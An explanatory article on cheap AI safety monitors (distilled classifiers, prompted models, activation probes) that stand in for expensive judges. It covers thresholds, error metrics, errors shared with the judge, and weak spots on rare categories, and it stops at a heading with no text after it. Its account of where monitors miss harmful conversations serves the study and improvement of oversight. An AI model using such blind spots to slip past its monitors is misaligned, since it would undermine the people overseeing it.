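# Where Cheap AI Monitors Disagree with the Expensive Judges They Replace

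## Cheap monitors and the judges they stand in for

A cheap monitor is a low-cost classifier that screens all or most of an AI system's traffic in place of an expensive judge, which is either a person or a strong language model. It might screen for users who want help with a bioweapon, or for an AI agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. To make a monitor, developers collect the judge's verdicts on a sample of conversations, then build a small classifier that gives roughly the same verdicts.

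Cheap monitors stand in for expensive judges because running the judge on every conversation would cost too much. A monitor that is itself a language model has to process each conversation a second time, and the larger the monitor, the more this costs. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for its larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A filter as large as the model it monitors would roughly double the cost. A judge that writes out its reasoning before each verdict costs even more. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which describes a model that reasons from a written policy to a verdict, lists the time and computation this takes among the model's limitations.

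Judges come in several forms. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had GPT-4o rate conversations from 1 to 10 for how much harm might follow from them, then checked a subset of its labels against human annotators. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) instead chose each label before the prompt was written. They had Claude models write about 70,000 prompts, half seeking information about bioweapons and half harmless, under a written "constitution" of permitted and restricted content. These labels record what the researchers requested, so they aren't quite judgments of what the models wrote.

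### Distilled classifiers

A distilled classifier is a small model trained on the verdicts or scores of a larger one. The term comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to transfer the accuracy of a large network, or of many networks averaged together, to one small enough to serve many users. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea.

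What should the small network copy? A hard label gives only the winning answer: this image shows a BMW. A soft label gives the large network's probability for every possible answer, and the losing answers turn out to carry information. A BMW has only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a much larger one than of passing for a carrot, and a small network that learns this has learned something about how the large one generalises. The trouble is that these probabilities sit so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened them with a "temperature", T. If the network gives answer i a raw score zᵢ, the softened probability is

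qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and raising T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

They also tried removing every 3 from the small network's training set. It then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After they raised the network's bias towards answering "3", which is a single number, it misread 14. So the network had learned what a 3 looks like from the soft labels on other digits, and most of the errors came from a misplaced cut-off. Monitors can fail in the same way when their scores rank cases well but their threshold suits different traffic.

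A monitor usually has only two answers, harmful or harmless, so its soft label is a single number, the probability of harm. If the judge gives a flagrant request 0.97 and a borderline one 0.55, hard labels record both as 1. Training adjusts the monitor's score p to minimise the cross-entropy, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where y is the judge's label, and the formula works as well for y = 0.55 as for y = 1. One would expect soft labels to help less with two answers than with many, because they can't show which wrong answers the judge found more plausible. The evidence is mixed. In *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026), soft labels raised the score of every selected probe on unfamiliar data, by between 0.007 and 0.055. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later Anthropic defence, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that hard labels did about as well.

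Developers today typically build a distilled classifier from a small pretrained language model. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the model's last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a class. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) kept the last layer and trained the model to finish a fixed sentence with "harmful" or "not". OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from the policy.

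### Prompted small models

A prompted small model needs no training set. The developer writes the policy as a question, attaches the conversation and asks for a 1 or a 0. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, compute a graded score from the probabilities the model assigns to the two digits, P(1) / (P(0) + P(1)). If the model reasons before answering, the probability of the final digit no longer reflects its confidence, so they ask it to state a score from 0 to 100 instead.

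The policy can be changed by editing a paragraph, but according to Martin and Roger, this approach gives up some of the accuracy and robustness that training brings. Training also has a side effect. Before they trained a model to spot harmful conversations, it correctly answered whether the user was French. Afterwards, it answered "yes" to that question when a conversation contained the kinds of harm it had seen in training. Further training on general instructions mostly fixed this.

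### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, rather than the text itself. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for each token (a word or a piece of one) as the model works through a conversation. Probes began as a diagnostic tool for finding out what information a network holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this use to Alain and Bengio in 2016. Safety researchers later turned probes into monitors.

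The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The monitor multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and the constant, and maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. Training finds the w and b that best fit the judge's labels and leaves the large model unchanged.

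This gives one score per token, and a conversation may have thousands of tokens. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) first averaged the activations over the whole input, so short dangerous passages had little effect when the surrounding text was long and harmless. That probe did worse than the smallest language model they tested. They then scored every token separately, kept a running average in which each new token counted for half, and took the highest value the average reached. This probe performed between two dedicated classifiers that used roughly 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model.

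The probe adds almost no computation, because the guarded model has already computed the activations. The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives an example with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version performs one multiplication and one addition per activation. With 46 layers of 4,096 activations, that is 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many. The dimensions in the example look wrong, because the configuration that Google published for the larger model has 62 layers of 5,376 activations. The probe would then need about 667 thousand operations and the classifier about 12,000 times as many, which makes no practical difference. McKenzie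 and colleagues put the saving from their own single-layer probe at about a million-fold.

Operation counts slightly understate the resources a probe uses. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured a probe inside a working server at Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared a graphics processor with the main model cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but this meant adding a fifth processor to the four already in use. Each model also needs its own probe. According to the GPT-5.6 system card (2026), OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers it has in live use separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

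### From the judge's labels to a threshold

Alfano and colleagues describe the whole process in unusual detail. They gathered about 52,000 training conversations from real use, outside vendors and automated attacks on their own model, Beam. A language model split each conversation into chunks containing a single request, action or explanation. The judge, also a language model, applied a fixed graph of policy questions to each chunk, using several calls per chunk. Uncertain answers led to narrower questions or to both branches being followed, and a chunk received a label only if every branch ended in the same verdict. That left just over a million labelled chunks, a little under a quarter of them harmful.

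They trained a probe of about 350,000 parameters on these labels. It has a small memory, so the score at each token also reflects what came earlier. They then ran the probe on conversations kept out of training to set its threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a case or passes it on. They chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations (a stricter version allowed 1%). This is calibration against the judge, which means setting and checking the monitor's scores and thresholds with cases the judge has labelled. The probe at the 5% setting caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in fresh test data and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a large language model that they prompted to do the same job and calibrated in the same way, caught 72.7% of harmful chunks.

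The tiny probe can beat Kimi K3, a large language model, without being better than the judge. Kimi K3 made one call per chunk, while the judge made many, and the probe was trained on the judge's results.

### Counting the errors

Figures like these depend on a few definitions. To illustrate them, suppose a monitor screens a million conversations, 1,000 of which are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
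|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, here 10%, and the two rates always add up to 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Raising the threshold moves cases from the top row to the middle row, so there are fewer false alarms and more misses.

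At a false-positive rate of 1%, only about one flag in twelve is a harmful conversation, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If the monitor blocks whatever it flags, it blocks nearly 10,000 harmless conversations in every million. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% at the same recall makes almost half the flags correct. This is why developers care so much about performance at very low false-positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) set their classifiers' thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

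The usual summary score, AUROC, reveals little about performance at very low false-positive rates. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. False-positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the plot's width and therefore contribute little to the area. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best of them caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model they tried caught 55%. Limiting the comparison to low false-positive rates can also reverse a ranking. On a set of isolated cybersecurity requests, the probe of Alfano and colleagues had a higher AUROC than any of three prompted language models,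 but all three beat it when the comparison covered only false-positive rates up to 10%.

Log-space AUROC is one fix. In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues plotted the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10% and measured the area under that part of the curve, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They judged recall at a single false-positive rate too noisy, because with 1,000 harmless test cases, a rate of 0.1% is one false alarm. Martin and Roger rescale the area to run from 0 to 1, which makes the score the average recall over the logarithmic range. Random guessing scores about 0.02 on this scale, compared with 0.5 on ordinary AUROC. The score also ignores false-positive rates below 0.1%, although the finished system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses only 0.05% of live traffic.

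All of these scores are averages over the cases the researchers chose to test. Alfano and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues both left out cases on which their judge was unsure, and those are surely among the most likely to produce disagreements, where the monitor and the judge give different verdicts. A recall of 93.1% also doesn't show which cases make up the other 6.9%. Those misses might be spread more or less at random through the traffic, or they might be concentrated in particular kinds of input, perhaps the ones for which a developer most wanted a judge.

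## Agreement with the judge and correctness

When a probe catches 93.1% of the chunks that a judge labelled harmful, the figure measures agreement with the judge. It measures correctness only to the extent that the judge is right. The monitor's rate of disagreement with the judge, the monitor's error rate and the judge's error rate are three different quantities. A developer can measure disagreement by running the monitor and the judge on the same conversations, but measuring either error rate requires an independent way to determine the correct labels.

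The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with the same problem in medicine, because manufacturers often compare a new test with an older one that makes mistakes of its own. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients, whose true condition a third, trusted method establishes. If the new test stands for the monitor and the older one for the judge, the four possible combinations come out like this:

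| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor right | 204 | 8 |
| Monitor wrong | 1 | 7 |

The monitor and the judge agree on 211 cases and are both wrong about 7 of them. They disagree on 9, and the monitor is right about 8 of those. With only two possible verdicts, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so

disagreement = monitor's error + judge's error − 2 × shared error

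which here is 8 + 15 − 2 × 7 = 9. The number of disagreements doesn't reveal that the monitor makes about half as many mistakes as the judge, and the shared errors drop out of it altogether. A monitor that copied this judge perfectly would have no disagreements and nearly twice as many errors, 15 instead of 8.

### Headline agreement figures

Suppose for now that the judge is always right. Of 10 million conversations, it would flag 1,000. The monitor catches 500 of these and wrongly flags another 9,500.

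| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitor flags | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Monitor does not flag | 500 | 9,989,500 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The monitor and the judge agree on 99.9% of conversations, although the monitor's recall is only 50%. If the monitor never flagged anything, agreement would rise to 99.99%, because the two would disagree only on the 1,000 harmful conversations, but recall would fall to zero.

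Almost all of the agreement comes from harmless conversations that neither the monitor nor the judge would flag. These are so numerous that the harmful ones barely affect the agreement figure. The figure therefore means little without the judge's flag rate, and even then it can hide large differences in what monitors catch. The FDA describes two tests that each agree with an older test 96.5% of the time, yet one catches 67.8% of the older test's positives and the other 97.6%. The agency discourages manufacturers from using overall agreement on its own.

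Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the monitor and the judge flagged independently at their usual rates. In the example, the monitor flags 0.1% of conversations and the judge 0.01%, so pₑ = 0.001 × 0.0001 + 0.999 × 0.9999 = 0.9989002. Kappa is then about 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with exactly 0 for the monitor that never flags.

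Kappa identifies the useless monitor, but it doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. A monitor that caught only 48 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and raised no false alarms would have a kappa of about 0.09, the same as the monitor that sends reviewers a large number of harmless conversations.

Recall by group shows which kinds of request the monitor misses. Suppose 900 of the judge's flags concern malware and 100 concern bioweapons, and the monitor catches 495 of the malware requests and 5 of the bioweapons requests. Overall recall is still 50% and kappa is still 0.09, but recall on bioweapons is 5%. The estimates for each group are noisier because they use fewer cases. With 100 cases, a measured recall of 5% is compatible with a true recall of about 2% to 11%.

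All of these figures also depend on whether the developer leaves out the cases the judge was unsure about, as Alfano and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues did. When a medical test gives equivocal results, FDA suggests calculating each figure twice, once counting those results as positive and once as negative. The same method would work for an unsure judge, and the difference between the two figures would show how much the omitted cases matter.

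### Doing well without matching the teacher

A small model (the "student") trained to imitate a large one (the "teacher") can do well at a task without giving the teacher's answers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes generalisation, how well the student predicts new data, from fidelity, how well it matches the teacher. The experiments mostly used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. In one experiment, the student had the same design as the teacher, so in principle it could have copied the teacher exactly. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to copy the teacher.

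Stanton and colleagues distilled five networks into one, and their best training recipe reached 86% agreement with the teacher on new images. Even that figure overstates the effect of distillation, because two accurate models agree on many cases by both being right. To separate imitation from shared accuracy, they also trained students to imitate a different teacher. Those students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

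A larger student hardly improved agreement, and neither did more or different training images, because the student didn't match the teacher even on the images it was trained on. After 5,000 passes through the data, one student agreed with an identically designed teacher on only 83.3% of those images. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student started with weights close enough to the teacher's, so the student could match the teacher almost exactly, but ordinary training didn't find the weights that did so.

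These were image classifiers with 100 answers to choose from, so we shouldn't expect the 86% to carry over to a monitor with two. Later papers disagree about how much a student's agreement with its teacher matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that students never fully matched their teachers, but those that came closer gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relationship in language models between this agreement and the student's performance.

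The same monitor can give different verdicts in two runs even when its accuracy is equal in both. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, studied how probes behave when a server processes requests in batches of a different size or rounds its arithmetic differently, both of which slightly alter the activations a probe reads. Khatri trained 768 probes on three open models to classify film reviews and spam, then compared verdicts on the same examples across pairs of runs. For probes that read the twentieth token the model generated, accuracy changed by 0.31 percentage points on average, while nine times as many verdicts changed (2.76%). For probes that read only the prompt, both numbers were tiny, and the share of verdicts that changed was twice the change in accuracy. Accuracy barely changed because about as many verdicts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

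Most of the verdict changes occurred because the two runs had produced different text. A rounding difference occasionally changed which word the model generated, and the responses differed from then on. At the twentieth token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the responses had diverged, compared with 0.15% where they matched. The probes themselves therefore look quite stable, though Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they work at low false-positive rates and on harder cases.

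Retraining changes more verdicts. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained four versions of Laya, a small model that picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. The versions differed only in their random starting point and all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, yet pairs of them disagreed on 9.5% of cases on average. A developer who retrains a monitor and gets the same recall may therefore be flagging a noticeably different set of conversations, and can only find out by comparing the old and new verdicts case by case.

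### Which of the judge's errors the monitor learns

Judge models make mistakes and tend to be overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) asked language models which of two responses people would prefer. GPT-4-turbo matched the majority of human annotators 72.4% of the time on one benchmark, but its confidence differed from its actual agreement rate by an average of 22 percentage points, with the error towards overconfidence. The gap was similar whether the researchers took the confidence from the model's probabilities or asked the model to state it. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, was off by 37 to 41 points. Showing GPT-4-turbo examples of individual annotators' choices and averaging over several simulated annotators cut its gap to under 10 points. Jung and colleagues used these estimates to decide when a stronger judge should take over, with a statistical guarantee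 of agreement with people.

These were 2024 models judging preferences, so the numbers may not apply to a current model judging harm. But overconfidence matters whenever a monitor trains on soft labels. If the judge gives 0.97 to requests that people would call harmful only 75% of the time, the monitor learns to give them 0.97 too.

Whether the monitor learns the judge's errors depends on their pattern. Suppose the judge mislabels a random fraction e of conversations, with e below one half. It then labels a fraction 1 − e of the harmful conversations and a fraction e of the harmless ones as harmful. Cross-entropy training moves the monitor's score towards the average label of conversations it represents similarly. With enough data, the monitor scores harmful conversations at 1 − e and harmless ones at e. If e is 0.1, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and any threshold between them separates the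 two groups perfectly, which makes the monitor more accurate than the judge whose labels it was trained on.

Suppose instead that the judge passes every harmful request phrased as a legal question. The average label for those requests is 0, so the monitor learns to score them near 0, and more labels from the same judge only reinforce the mistake. A monitor too simple to recognise legal phrasing might avoid the mistake, since it would group these requests with others that the judge labelled correctly. In general, a student model trained on another model's labels learns the errors it is able to reproduce. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes simulations with artificial errors, some random and some that the student could imitate exactly, in which the structure of the errors greatly affected the result.

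Khan and Misri tested a version of this by corrupting Laya's training labels. Replacing 10% of them at random had no detectable effect, and replacing 20% at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the wrong option that Laya most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Random errors did largely cancel out, since Laya still got 78.1% of the test cases right with about 39% of its training labels wrong at random.

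Each of those results comes from a single run, and the researchers used the test set to decide which options were confusable, which may exaggerate the difference. However, a judge with a blind spot could do more damage than the errors in this experiment did. About four in five labels were still right, so the correct answer remained the majority label, whereas a real blind spot might leave no correct labels for some kinds of request.

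The errors of language-model judges seem to be systematic rather than random. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that wrong labels from Llama 3 reflected the relationships between categories. Errors are also mostly misses or mostly false alarms, depending on the judge. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of judges on human-rights violations, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, Fanar by about fourteen to one in one set-up. *SARSteer* (2025) reports the opposite for a judge of responses from audio models. Compared with human labels on 500 responses, the judge missed 3 and wrongly flagged 43, because it reacted to alarming topics in safe responses. A monitor trained on that judge would probably make the same mistake.

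A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. Small classifiers can make this unevenness worse. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that training them on a language model's labels lowered their accuracy and made their predictions less stable, especially for the rarer categories.

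### Shared errors

When the monitor and the judge make the same mistake, no disagreement brings it to anyone's attention. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Applied to harmful conversations, let the monitor miss a share p₁, let the judge miss a share p₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

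p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

and it can never exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂. If the monitor misses 10% and the judge 5%, independent errors would mean that both miss 0.5%. If the monitor also misses everything the judge does, the figure is 5%. At a correlation of 0.28 it is about 2.3%, so nearly half of the judge's misses would go unnoticed even if a developer investigated every disagreement.

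Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open models assess true and false claims, either by answering in text or through probes on their activations. Both members of a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims when answering in text and 9.1% when the researchers used probes. The whole improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since errors were at least as correlated between probes on different models (0.28) as between the models' text answers (0.25).

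Cheap classifiers and expensive judges also tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two cheap classifiers with three language-model judges on work that people had already graded. In the cases where one of the classifiers, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may reflect a difference in grading habits, since most of the judges rated work lower than people did. Across 27 comparisons of accuracy, Jev was significantly more accurate than a language model in four and significantly less accurate in four.

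A second strong model from another company may not expose the errors that a monitor shares with its judge, because it may make them too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models were much less correlated with those of small open models, with an average correlation of 0.07. A small monitor might therefore be a useful independent check on a frontier judge, though training it on that judge's verdicts probably makes it less independent.

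### The judge as a standard

An obvious objection to measuring monitors against judges is that the judge is the wrong standard. A monitor tuned to match the judge inherits its blind spots and is marked down when it is right and the judge is wrong. Probes even outperform language-model judges on some inputs. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections to them.

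The objection is especially strong when harm is rare. In the earlier example, the judge flags 1,000 of 10 million conversations. If 500 of those flags are mistakes, a perfect monitor would flag only the other 500, plus any harmful conversations the judge missed, so its recall measured against the judge would be 50%. The judge would have to be wrong about only one harmless conversation in 20,000 for this to happen. FDA's medical example shows the same effect. When the share of patients with the disease falls from 23% to 7% and neither test changes, the share of the older test's positives that the new test catches falls from 90.9% to 76.8%.

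There may be no better measure of correctness than agreement with the judge. The FDA defines a reference standard as the "best available method" and accepts that such a standard is sometimes wrong. No laboratory test can settle whether a conversation about pathogens breaks a policy. Someone has to read it and decide, and people also make mistakes and disagree with one another. Disagreement with the judge also matters to a developer who would have run the judge on everything if they could afford to, because it shows how decisions changed when the cheap monitor replaced the judge. If the judge consistently misses some kind of violation, the developer can correct the judge, relabel the training data and retrain the monitor.

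I think this reply justifies using the judge for training and routine measurement, but only if someone also measures the judge's errors.

A judge validated in one setting may not be reliable in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's outputs were less reliable on other models' outputs.

People can save money by reviewing only the disagreements, but the FDA warns against using such a review to revise the results. In the example with 220 patients, correcting the older test wherever the trusted method contradicts it raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, while the seven shared errors stay in the table as correct results. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise apparent agreement. To estimate either error rate, people must also label a sample of the conversations on which the monitor and the judge agree, including some that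 neither flagged.

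## Rare and unfamiliar inputs

In theory, a cheap monitor trained to copy an expensive judge should make most of its extra mistakes on rare kinds of input. Training minimises the average loss over all the training examples, and a rare group adds little to that average. A small model doesn't have the capacity to fit everything, so it gets the lowest average loss by fitting the common groups well, even if it fits the rare ones poorly.

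The arithmetic about averages is sound. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, write a classifier's average error as

E = Σ P(g) × err(g)

where P(g) is the share of examples that belong to group g and err(g) is the error rate within that group. Suppose questions about bioweapons make up 0.1% of the training examples. A monitor that goes from getting all of them right to getting all of them wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to its average error. An improvement of 0.2 points on everything else would more than make up for it.

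But P(g) is a share of the training examples, not of the traffic. A developer can't control how many users ask about bioweapons, but can decide how many such questions go into training. Half of the prompts in the 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, sought information about bioweapons. A kind of input may also be common in traffic but absent from training. A group with no training examples adds nothing to the loss, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The monitor's performance on that group depends on how well what it learned from other examples carries over.

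### Categories with few training examples

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, tested directly what happens to a rare category. They had Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, sort about 97,000 prompts into seven categories of harm or none. They then trained much smaller students on its labels. Self-harm was the rarest category, with roughly 1,300 prompts. To compensate, they multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negatives to positives, up to a limit of 12. For self-harm, this comes to about 8.

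Removing these weights from the cheapest neural student lowered its F1 on self-harm from 0.573 to 0.196. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) The student also flagged fewer prompts overall, both harmful and harmless. Its recall over all harmful prompts fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and its false-positive rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0%.

A category can suffer when it makes up a small share of the training data, but the student may still have learned what self-harm looks like. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, and a model that sees few positive examples of a category gives every input a lower score for that category. When Hinton and colleagues trained a network without any examples of the digit 3, adjusting a single number removed most of its errors on 3s. A lower threshold might have recovered much of the lost recall here too,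 but the researchers didn't try it.

With the weights in place, self-harm was far from the weakest category. Llama Guard scored 0.684 on it, and students with 22 million and 66 million parameters came within about 0.02 of that. The largest student, with 500 million parameters, fell short by 0.14, its biggest loss in any category. The teacher and these students all did worst on harmful advice, illicit acts and sensitive information. da Cruz Filho and colleagues suspect that the category definitions are at fault, rather than the small models' capacity.

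### What compressed models forget

The idea that small models lose accuracy mainly on rare cases comes largely from research on image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied pruning, which sets most of a network's weights to zero, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. They didn't study distillation. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared their accuracy class by class on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

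Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. In 637 classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change. Chance alone would produce about 50 such classes at the 5% significance level, so 637 is far too many to be chance. The 68 found after removing 30% of the weights are weak evidence of a real effect. After 90% removal, some classes did better than average and others worse, with the losses concentrated in fewer classes than the gains.

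ImageNet's classes are balanced, so class size can't explain this. Hooker and colleagues picked out the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the full networks'. Even the full networks got only 39.8% of a sample of these images right, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. Eighty-five people then examined 1,230 images. They judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images with changed answers and 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the first group and 9% of the second required telling apart close categories, such as two kinds of crab. Pruning mostly changed answers on images that were already hard or ambiguous. The closest equivalents in monitoring are probably the conversations on which the judge is unsure.

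Pruned networks were also less accurate than full networks on unfamiliar images. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy, in relative terms, by 40% on images with one kind of artificial noise and by 8% on images with altered brightness.

In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied a group that was actually rare. They trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights raised the false-positive rate by a relative 50% for men and 6% for women. They concluded that compression sacrifices uncommon attributes to preserve overall performance.

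The false-negative rates show the opposite pattern. A false positive among the men is a non-blond man labeled blond, and non-blond men are common in the data. The rare group is blond men, and compression raised the share of them that the network missed from 62.7% to about 68%. For blond women, the share rose from 19.1% to about 27%. The increase was smaller for blond men because the full network already missed most of them. If the full network were a judge and the pruned one its monitor, they would share most of their errors on blond men.

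More capacity doesn't reliably help rare groups either. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that a larger model can do worse on minority groups even as its average error falls. This happened when the data contained a feature that goes with the right answer for the majority but not for the minority. But *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that larger models generally did no worse on their worst group, and that larger pretrained models often did better. Since developers usually build distilled classifiers from pretrained models, the second paper is probably the better guide for monitors.

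### Uneven errors from distillation

Lukasik and colleagues compared a student trained partly on a teacher's soft labels with the same student trained only on the original labels. Their figures therefore measure how distillation changed the student, not how often it disagreed with its teacher. On ImageNet, with a teacher and student of 34 layers each, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. The student had the same design as its teacher, so it didn't do worse on those classes because it had less capacity than the teacher. The drop was smaller with larger models, falling from 3.8 points with 18 layers each to 0.4 points with 50 layers each.

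Lukasik and colleagues then made some classes rare, so that the most common class had 100 times as many training examples as the rarest. On a dataset with 100 classes, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 3.3 points when the data were balanced but lowered it by 1.5 points when they weren't. On a dataset with 10 classes, it raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points despite the imbalance. They concluded that rarity by itself doesn't predict whether distillation does harm, since a model can learn some classes from a few examples.

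The teacher's own mistakes were a better predictor. When the researchers sorted the 100 unbalanced classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy, the teacher leaned towards a wrong answer, on average, in five of them. The student generally did even worse than the teacher in those groups. They tried a remedy that relies on the teacher less where it is unreliable:

loss = (1 − α) × loss on the true label + α × loss on the teacher's label

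Ordinary distillation uses the same α, the weight on the teacher's predictions relative to the true labels, for every class. An adjusted version lowered α for classes the teacher handled badly, down to zero if necessary. Accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.3% without distillation, 0.9% with ordinary distillation and 4.2% with the adjusted version, which also improved average accuracy. A monitor trained only on a judge's verdicts has no true labels, so someone would have to label examples from the categories the judge gets wrong to use this remedy.

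Distillation can also affect classes unevenly even when none of them is rare. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) found significant effects in up to 41% of classes on balanced image datasets. Raising the distillation temperature, which softens the teacher's labels, brought the student closer to its teacher. For one pair of models on ImageNet, the number of classes that differed significantly between teacher and student fell from 397 of 1,000 at a temperature of 2 to 206 at a temperature of 5.

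### Gemini probes trained on short prompts

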